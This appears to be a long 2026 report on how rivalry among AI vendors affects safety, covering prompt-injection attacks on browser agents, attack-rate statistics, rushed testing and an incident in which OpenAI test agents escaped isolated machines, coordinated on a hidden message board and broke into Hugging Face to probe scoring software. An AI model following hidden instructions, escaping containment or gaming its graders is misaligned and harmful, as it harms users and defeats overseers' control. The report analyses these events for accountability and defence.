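| Google's agent in Chrome | January 28, 2026, for paying users in the United States | Had named it in December as the main new threat to such browsers |

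Within weeks, Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit post could make Perplexity's Comet browser open the user's Gmail account and start a password recovery. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reports that Perplexity's attempted fix was incomplete. Brave had a commercial reason to look for the flaw and publicize it, so in this case competition helped users learn about a danger.

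Anthropic started much more cautiously. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that testers could restrict Claude to particular websites and had to confirm high-risk actions such as purchases, and that Anthropic blocked Claude from financial services. In an earlier test without these protections, Claude followed instructions in a fake email to delete the user's messages "for security reasons" and emptied the inbox without asking.

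OpenAI released Atlas to a far larger audience, although only paying customers got its agent. Fortune (2025) reported that users were posting successful attacks within days of the release. One attack hid a "copy to clipboard" action in a web page button, so an agent that clicked it could replace what the user had copied with an attacker's link. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to systems for detecting and blocking attack campaigns, a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and another that requires the user to watch while the agent is on a sensitive site.

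Microsoft kept its Windows agents switched off by default and told people to turn them on only if they understood the security implications. It also gave the agents their own accounts on the computer, with limited access to the user's files. Google added a second model that checks each action its agent proposes. The second model doesn't read the web page, so text on the page can't influence the check directly.

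The order of the launches is consistent with vendors hurrying because of each other, but doesn't prove that they did. Anthropic opened its extension to all paying customers two months after Atlas appeared, but it had also reported much better defenses a few weeks before opening it, which would explain the date equally well. No internal document from any of these companies has shown a manager accepting the flaw because a rival had already shipped.

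### What the attack rates measure

Vendors test their agents by planting malicious instructions and counting how often the agent follows them. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in some of the published tests.

| Test | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, May 2026 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
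| Claude Fable 5.1 in a browser, September 2026 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 operating a computer, September 2026 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 writing software, September 2026 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| The same software test with a stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

For its pilot, Anthropic used 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. CCStartup reported that the safeguards also cut the success rate of four browser-specific attack types from 35.7% to zero. The figures for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat, and those for Fable 5.1 come from the system card Anthropic published on September 1, 2026.

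OpenAI reports its results differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for the three GPT-5.6 models. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, depending on the model. When the user typed the malicious instruction directly, the most capable model failed about 0.05% of the time. For GPT-5.5, released in April, OpenAI had published a score that covered only attacks it already knew about that came through connectors, the links between ChatGPT and other services.

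These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the products, because the strength of the attacker can matter more than the model. The last two rows of the table have the same model and the same 40 test scenarios, but Gray Swan, the security company that built the attacker, had trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised the success rate sixfold. The attacker had also practiced on the test scenarios, which real criminals usually can't do, so 56.87% is probably an overestimate of the danger. Tests that use a fixed list of old attacks are likely to underestimate it.

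The measured risk also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. With safeguards on, the weaker attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but it had 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios and got through at least once in 18 of them. The attempt rate is closer to the danger from a single malicious page, while the scenario rate is a better guide to the danger from a criminal who can keep trying.

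Even results for one model can differ widely. Anthropic reports on a support page that attacks combining known techniques succeed less than 0.08% of the time against Opus 4.8 with safeguards, about a sixth of the 0.5% in that model's system card. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker combining many known techniques succeeded about 1% of the time against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Newer models later reduced the rate on Anthropic's original browser test to zero, so the company replaced it with a test that uses stronger attacks by professional testers. On the new test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Counting only attacks that the model encountered raises the new figure somewhat, but most of the gap probably exists because the earlier attacks were too easy.

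The 0% for Fable 5.1 in a browser deserves the same caution. Anthropic ran 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios, 1,100 in all. When no attempt succeeds, statisticians commonly set the upper limit for the true success rate at 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives about 0.3% here. That assumes the attempts are independent, but ten attempts at one scenario are probably very similar. Counting scenarios instead of attempts gives a limit of about 2.7%, and only for the kinds of attack Anthropic tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning about its alignment tests, saying that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings."

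The tests also showed that one safeguard can weaken another. When Anthropic's filter against hacking flags a request to Fable 5.1, it can pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack went through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

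The fairest comparison between vendors is a benchmark that Gray Swan runs itself, using 1,804 attacks from public contests. An attacker who gets 15 attempts has a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1. The chance is 9.2% against the best competing model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Anthropic published these results in its own system card, and its models ran with their standard filters on, while other vendors' public versions may or may not include extra protection. Still, such differences don't easily explain a gap this wide. A vendor that does well on a shared test can use the result to win customers, which gives its rivals a reason to improve.

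Vendors also choose which result to put first. In June 2026, Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. A month later, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. The analysis found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Both claims about Mythos 5 can be true, since a model can improve on one set of attacks and get worse on another.

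A customer's risk of a break-in depends on how often criminals try as well as on these percentages. Successful attacks also tend to cluster, because an email that fools one copy of a model will often fool most copies doing the same task, while most other emails will fool almost none. At an average success rate of 0.5%, a malicious email that reaches 100,000 agents is therefore more likely to fool most of them or almost none than to fool about 500. A vendor may see months of failed attacks and then a great many thefts in one day.

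### Which reports count as flaws

Vendors mostly sort reports of prompt injection by their consequences. Google's reward program for AI flaws, opened in October 2025, pays for reports of hidden instructions that change a victim's account or send private data to an attacker, but not for reports of a chatbot saying something it should refuse to say. Microsoft likewise treated an attack called EchoLeak as a critical flaw and fixed it in June 2025. In that attack, a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data without anyone clicking anything.

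OpenAI works in a similar way but finds many of the attacks itself. It trained a model to attack its browser agent by rewarding successful attacks. The attacking model can try an idea in a simulation, read how the agent reasoned about it, and improve the attack before using it. When the attacking model finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and adjusts the surrounding safeguards. The company thus tries to block each attack that works but accepts the general weakness behind them, which it says is unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved.'"

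Some cases are hard to classify as either a flaw or intended behavior. In September 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that Gemini followed instructions written in characters that people can't see. Google declined to act, saying that an attacker could exploit this only by deceiving the user, though users can hardly be expected to notice invisible text.

In October 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that hidden text could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue, outside the scope of its program for security flaws, but later said this was a mistake. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor used the same method against Cowork, Anthropic's new agent for office work. According to VentureBeat, the attack worked against both a small Claude model and Opus 4.5, the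 most capable Claude model at the time.

Vendors also have a lot of discretion in how they rate the severity of attacks. Anthropic says it checked by hand every attack that still got through in its latest browser tests and found that all of them were in "low-severity scenarios." It hasn't published those scenarios, so customers can't judge the severity for themselves.

Users bear some of the risk. OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless it needs access, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to give narrow instructions. A broad request such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" leaves too much room for hidden text to influence the agent. The advice is sensible, but users who follow all of it give up part of what makes an agent attractive.

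Simon Willison, an independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, considers it unfair to ask people who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious actions. People who see dozens of confirmation requests also stop reading them. Anthropic has partly accepted this argument. When it moved Claude in Chrome from beta to general release in 2026, it let the agent approve its own actions by default if an automatic check found that they were safe and matched the request. This check may well be safer than relying on a user who has stopped reading. But when it fails, the user may have no chance to step in, and the evidence that it works comes from the kind of tests that Anthropic has already had to replace once.

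### Why it can pay to sell first and fix later

Long before AI agents, economists studied firms that release software first and fix it later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that can release a product early with many bugs or later with fewer, and can pay to repair it after release.

The key assumption is that a software patch costs about the same however many people install it. A $1 million patch costs $1,000 per customer for a product with 1,000 customers, but 10 cents per customer for one with 10 million. A carmaker replacing a $100 part, by contrast, has to pay for one in every car. A software firm therefore benefits from releasing early, gaining many customers, and spreading the cost of repairs over them. The published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* finds that, for comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist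 selling physical goods, but spends more on support afterward.

The paper also concludes that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The monopolist keeps only part of the value that customers get from having the product sooner, so it has too little reason to release early. When Arora and colleagues add a competitor, the firm whose product offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, and it invests more in patching.

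The model supports the claim that competition leads vendors to release flawed software earlier, but not that this is always bad, since a monopolist would have released it too late.

The first part of this argument applies well to prompt injection, because a vendor can update an agent on its own servers for all customers at once, which makes repairs even cheaper to deliver than the patches of 2003. The reassuring part applies less well, because OpenAI's updates stop particular types of attack but leave the underlying weakness in place. A patch also can't recover stolen contracts, and the clients named in them never chose to use the agent.

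### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a vendor can release an agent now or wait a month. Releasing now earns it an extra $40 million but adds a 2% chance of $5 billion in harm to customers and others. These figures are invented.

The expected harm is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. The vendor expects to bear 20% of it through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, which comes to $20 million. It therefore gains $20 million on average by releasing now, even though the expected harm is two and a half times its extra profit. It would wait only if it bore more than 40% of the harm, because 40% of $100 million equals the $40 million it would give up. In general, a firm that cares only about its own profit waits if

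its share of the harm > extra profit / (added chance of harm × size of the harm).

Now suppose a rival is about to launch a similar agent. Customers who choose an agent this month may stay with it, so the extra month is worth $70 million to the vendor. The vendor would then wait only if it bore more than 70% of the harm.

| Share of the harm that the vendor bears | Decision without a rival | Decision with a rival |
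|---|---|---|
| 20% | Release | Release |
| 50% | Wait | Release |
| 80% | Wait | Wait |

The rival changes the decision only if the vendor bears between 40% and 70% of the harm. A vendor that bears less, such as 20%, would release early even without competition. An early release in a crowded market is therefore weak evidence that rivalry caused it.

Much of the additional $30 million is also business that one vendor takes from another, so society gains little from it. If both vendors release early, their advantages may largely cancel out. But the expected harm doubles to about $200 million if each release adds its own 2%.

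The decision depends heavily on the 2% estimate, which nobody can measure. If the true figure were 0.5%, the expected harm would be $25 million, and releasing the agent would be profitable even for a vendor that bore all of that harm. Managers who sincerely disagree about the risk can reach opposite decisions, and a manager under pressure can pick the lower estimate. Published attack rates can't resolve the disagreement because they don't measure how often criminals will try or how much they will steal.

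If a vendor knows that a security flaw can be fixed in a month, delaying the release until then removes most of the danger. Without a known fix, a month's delay spares customers a month of exposure and gives the vendor time to make whatever improvements it can. A vendor that waited for a complete solution might never release its agent.

### The case for early release and the replies

Vendors argue that they learn things from real use that they can't learn from laboratory tests. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing library of attacks that come from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Only a released product can supply attacks found by monitoring real use. Anthropic says it ran the pilot to test the extension while strengthening its defenses, and that those defenses gave it the confidence to release the product generally.

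This is a good argument for a pilot but a much weaker one for a launch to everyone. A thousand testers can encounter many kinds of hostile page, and a successful attack can reach only those thousand people. The same attack on a product with 10 million users could reach ten thousand times as many. The argument fits Anthropic's first steps well, but it fits OpenAI's launch of Atlas less well because that launch exposed far more users than the company needed to learn how attacks work.

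OpenAI's own account also suggests that it could have learned more before the launch. The update it described in December 2025 responded to a type of attack that its automated attacker had found in internal testing. The automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or in tests by human experts. OpenAI says it started building defenses long before it released Atlas, and it may not have had the automated attacker ready in October. But if internal testing could find such attacks two months after release, a later launch would have protected users from some of them.

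The other defense is that users gain from having the product now. In the worked example, if the extra month gave customers $80 million of value beyond what they paid, the total benefit would be $120 million, more than the expected harm. OpenAI compares prompt injection to web scams, which no one has eliminated but which don't stop people from using the web. An imperfect agent can also be safer than a person who clicks on everything.

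Critics reply that the comparison with people understates the danger, because one well-made attack may work on every copy of an agent, while people have to be fooled one at a time. Willison (2025) called the 11.2% attack success rate that remained after Anthropic's first safeguards "catastrophic." He credited the company with devoting most of its announcement to the risks, but had trouble imagining how releasing such agents could be a good idea without fully reliable protection. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out nearly all useful software. It is more convincing for agents that can move money or read private mail, where one successful attack can do lasting damage, than for an agent that compares prices while logged out.

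Vendors could therefore reduce the danger before the flaw is solved by giving agents fewer permissions by default. OpenAI recommends logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need the user's accounts, but leaves the choice to the user. Making it the default would protect people who never read the advice, but it would also make the agent less convenient than a competing agent that starts logged in.

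## When a release date overrides a safety warning

Vendors that sold browser agents knew about prompt injection and told their customers about it. A tight release date, by contrast, can keep a vendor from finding a flaw, or lead managers to set aside a warning from an employee who has found one.

### How a rival's launch becomes a deadline

When a competitor is close, executives can limit a safety team's work by choosing a release date, and seldom need to tell the team to do less. Once the date is set, marketing staff plan a launch, engineers reserve computing power for new users, and large customers hear what to expect, so the date becomes hard to move. Final safety tests need a finished model, so they come near the end, and any delay in training shortens them unless somebody postpones the launch.

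Suppose a vendor plans 12 weeks for training, 6 for safety tests and 2 for writing the system card. A rival announces a new model, and the vendor moves its launch forward by 3 weeks. Training then overruns by 2 weeks, leaving only 3 of the 8 weeks meant for testing and writing, although nobody decided to cut the safety work by more than half.

Companies delay or cut back other safety work for different reasons. A system card doesn't make a product work better, so few customers notice if it comes out late. Monitoring uses computing power (about 20% extra for OpenAI's new system, by Constantin's account) and needs people to read the alerts. Repairs to a company's internal network can take months, and no single launch depends on them, so managers can keep postponing them.

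When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Sam Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would move up some of its releases, according to Fortune (2025). That December he declared a "code red" in response to Google's latest Gemini model and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. An opinion article in Built In argued that the order would speed up deployment before the safeguards were ready. That fear is reasonable, but an order to concentrate on one product isn't evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety tests.

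The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is better evidence. OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the company squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google's conference, and that an analysis finished after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The accounts rely on unnamed people, but together they cover every step from Google's conference to the choice of launch date, the rushed tests and the finding that came too late to affect the release.

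### Short tests and missing reports in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that such haste had become normal at OpenAI. Eight people familiar with the company's testing said that staff and outside groups now had days to assess a new model, where they had once had months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3 got less than a week. The sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

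OpenAI's answer is partly convincing. A computer can run a fixed set of questions in hours, but looking for dangers that nobody has thought of takes longer. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

That same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was better at programming than GPT-4o, without a safety report. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get a system card. OpenAI already had more capable models, so the risk of catastrophe was probably low. But customers also face ordinary risks. SplxAI, a security company, soon tested both models in about 1,000 simulated cases and reported that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed misuse more often than GPT-4o.

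Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a first, short model card for it three weeks later. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports for all significant new models. It said that the March release was "experimental" and that the documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Anyone could use the model in the meantime. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

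xAI waited longer still. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission in public, which cost them nothing and may have been good for their employers.

Google and OpenAI both defended their delayed reports by appealing to a definition, either of "frontier" or of a real release. A company that sets these definitions itself can delay a report without admitting that it has broken a promise. None of these cases proves that a rival caused the delay, since Google might have labeled an early version experimental anyway. But each company released a product to customers before telling them about the risks.

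### Scores for keeping promises

Researchers have tried to measure how well vendors keep their commitments. The most direct attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight promises companies made to the White House in 2023 into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had kept them. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on several areas of safety practice. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their models.

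| Study | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | 16 | OpenAI highest at 83%; average just over half |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic and OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, the rest in the D range |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 | Average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 |

In the study by Wang and colleagues, companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. A zero means the company published no evidence, so a firm with excellent but secret defenses would score the same as a firm with none. The fall in the transparency index is also hard to interpret, because Stanford changed the questions and added companies between the two editions.

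All three studies rely mainly on what companies disclose, which is a serious limitation. OpenAI ranked first in one and tied for first in another, but it later said it had not been running its best monitoring on some of its most dangerous tests in 2026. None of the studies compares a company's conduct before and after a rival's launch, so they can't show whether competition lowered the scores.

Promises that contain a number are easier to check. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker report summarized by Tech Brew. The pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, to be spent over four years, so there is some room to argue about how much it owed. But a shortfall that large would be consistent with the pledge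 only if the company planned to make it up later, and it closed the team after less than a year.

Publication has since improved. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both issue system cards for their leading models. Since January, California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can no longer avoid the requirement by calling the model something else. But the law doesn't set a minimum duration for testing. System cards also mostly cover models that a company has decided to sell, while the worst known failures of 2026 happened during training and testing.

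### The emails before the break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that they worried the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by Business Standard. The employees said the company added no security measures.

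The investigation describes this as part of a pattern. Independent researchers told the Times they had found flaws that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on isolated virtual computers to contain them. The agents got around that isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

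The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answers but wrongly assumed that the scoring software would also check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that software worked.

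OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response |
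| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff shut the service down, removed the agents' access and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began to stop the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

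The attack on Hugging Face happened between July 11 and July 13, between the last two rows. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site in much the same way. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

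The missing safeguard was the kind of monitoring the two employees had asked about. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff if the model seems to be misbehaving. Before July it used this software on many training runs and most of its internal programming work, but not on the hacking tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The older monitors may not have caught the problem as early, because OpenAI improved them during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

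### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and alignment, and delayed Astra. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

Another new rule addresses what went wrong on June 27. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof for those alerts from people who want to stop a test to people who want to continue it, and an approaching launch date is not evidence that an alert is false. OpenAI also says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

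OpenAI is also working on the security of its internal networks. In August, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security, according to one unnamed person cited in a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). On November 2, OpenAI announced that it would bring outside researchers into a new "security sprint" (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026).

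OpenAI was more defensive in its public answers to the two newspaper investigations than in its own report on the break-in, where it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred." It told the Times that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organizations and invests heavily in defending itself. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job."

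Outsiders haven't been able to check much of this. METR and Redwood Research jointly investigated how the agents behaved, but OpenAI's own conduct was outside their remit, so they didn't examine why nobody stopped the tests. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained, citing the Times, that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only a single week. Fortune (2026) also gives the period as July 7 to July 13. According to METR, the agreed period began on June 26, but virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

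METR was otherwise fairly positive about the access it got. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying."

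### Was competition the cause?

The claim that rivalry led to the break-in has three parts: that rivals made OpenAI set an early release date, that the date made executives reject the warning, and that the lack of monitoring let the attack go ahead.

The best evidence is for the employees' warning and the reply to it. Times reporters saw the messages in which the employees raised their concerns, and the reported reply gave the release schedule as the reason for going ahead. The claim that nothing changed afterward comes from the employees, though OpenAI's account of which tests it monitored is consistent with it.

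There is less evidence that rivals drove the schedule. The reply, as reported, concerned releasing models on time and didn't mention a competitor. A company may also want to release on time because it has promised customers something or needs the revenue. Reuters reported more direct evidence of competitive pressure. Five people told it that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board over several years, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. These are employees' impressions of executives' motives, retold by unnamed sources. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, made a similar claim under his own name when he wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security," but he was describing the industry in general, not a particular test.

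It's also unclear how much a release date affected the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI describes it as an internal research model that it never intended to release, so executives can hardly have rushed it to market. The tests did include GPT-5.6 Sol, and a decision not to pay for monitoring may have affected every model tested in the same way. But nobody has published evidence that a deadline influenced the on-call staff on June 27 or the decision to resume on July 7. In late May the problem seems to have been communication, since the people who could have stopped the work apparently didn't understand what their colleagues had seen.

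Sabin reports that two other vendors, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release tests. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so Google is unlikely to be an exception, even though it hasn't announced such a break-in. No emails like OpenAI's have become public from Anthropic, Meta or Google. Perhaps nobody there raised the alarm, managers listened to those who did, or the messages never leaked.

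If several companies had similar failures, a fault peculiar to OpenAI can't fully explain them. The common cause might be competition, but it might equally be that models became good at hacking faster than anyone had prepared for. OpenAI had tested its isolated computers, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. A vendor without rivals could have been surprised too, although it might have run fewer tests at once and had more time to look into the June 27 alert.

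### Growth and an older habit

Rapid growth would explain some of the failures even if OpenAI had no rivals. Its sales had tripled in a year. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that the staff grew from just over 1,000 to more than 3,000 during his year there, and that everything breaks when a company expands that quickly. The message lost in May fits his description well. But growth and competition are hard to separate, because a company hires that fast partly to keep others from taking the market.

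Investors may also add pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that a company preparing for a share listing has good reason to look lean. OpenAI disputes that it broke up the team. Reuters also notes that extra security could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares. A company with no close competitor would still want to impress investors, so some of the haste that employees blame on rivals may come from the need to raise money.

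The strongest argument for blaming OpenAI's security culture is that the complaints began when there was hardly a chatbot market to compete for. According to Reuters, some employees were raising concerns before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, afterward warned the board that the company wasn't doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said it disagreed with much of what he claimed about its security.

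One weakness employees complained about was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store does not contain the model weights. A single store suits a small research group whose members trust each other. It became more dangerous as the company grew, and again when AI agents became able to search through more code than a thief could once have handled. In October 2026 federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to look up internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

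Competition probably didn't create OpenAI's weak security but may well have prolonged it. Separating the code and limiting access would have slowed researchers down for months and produced nothing to show customers. If the report about the production engineers is right, OpenAI moved a quarter of them to security work within about six weeks of the break-in, so it evidently had the people to do this earlier but had them doing something else.

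## Customers, liability and common rules as pressure towards safety

OpenAI moved staff to security work only after the Hugging Face break-in. Customers, courts and legislators can press vendors to make such changes before an accident. In the worked example of a release decision for AI agents, the vendor released early because its extra profit exceeded the share of the expected harm it would pay for. Outsiders can change that result by reducing the reward for speed or raising that share. They can also make the vendor's conduct more visible, because buyers can reward only the precautions they know about.

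### Companies that build on someone else's model

Competition can raise safety when the companies that cause accidents also pay for them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build competing products on one supplier's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong legal advice about cancellations. Each accident costs the agency money, through a fine or a damaged reputation.

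The supplier first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each company then bargains with the supplier over a fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. A company's cost per sale is

a + b/N^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. N is the amount of safety data behind the product. It equals k + n^ρ, where k is the company's own data and n is the supplier's. The supplier's data fits each company's task less well, so ρ is between 0 and 1.

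If λ is the price of one more piece of data, and A is how strongly the company's profit depends on its costs, the company adds data until

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Competition affects A because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its competitors. The company counts those customers as a gain, although the industry gains nothing. The table shows the resulting amounts of safety data, calculated from Tsoy's formulas for fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1. The value for two competing companies is 100.

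| Number of companies | If they compete | If they maximize their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 |

In the model, competing companies invest more in safety than a cartel maximizing the industry's profit would, and the gap grows with the number of companies. But more competitors do not always mean more safety. Each company invests less when there are five competitors than when there are two, because it has fewer sales to protect. Investment can rise again in a very crowded market, because a supplier with many customers has more reason to do the training itself.

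When a company pays for its own accidents, the chance to take a rival's customers is a reason to be careful, whereas in the release decision that chance was a reason to hurry.

The supplier has weaker incentives. It doesn't pay for accidents, and it gains from safety only through higher fees, which capture part of what a safer model is worth to its customers. If ρ is 0.5 and the supplier has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as its customers still add training of their own. If it instead charges by the amount of text processed, as AI vendors usually do for API access, and serves the five companies in the table, the figure falls to about an eighth. The customers would gain by jointly paying for more safety data, but they bargain separately.

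AI vendors are the suppliers here, so they have the weaker incentive. However, Tsoy's supplier has no competitor, so the main model offers little insight into the effects of rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. It also leaves out catastrophes.

### Whether rivals make vendors fix flaws faster

Better measurements exist for older software. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) studied how long vendors took to fix security flaws. Several vendors often share a flaw, and because their number varies, the study could estimate how the presence of other vendors affected how quickly each one fixed it.

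They found that competition for customers, who can compare vendors' responses, brought patches forward by 52 days on average. Attackers can also learn of a flaw from the first patch released for it, so the other affected vendors have to hurry even if they sell to different customers. This separate effect brought patches forward by about 24 days. Vendors with larger sales also patched faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10% of additional sales.

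These figures come from a workshop paper. The journal version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), again found both effects. Flaws that many vendors share may also get more attention from researchers and the press, which could explain some of the difference.

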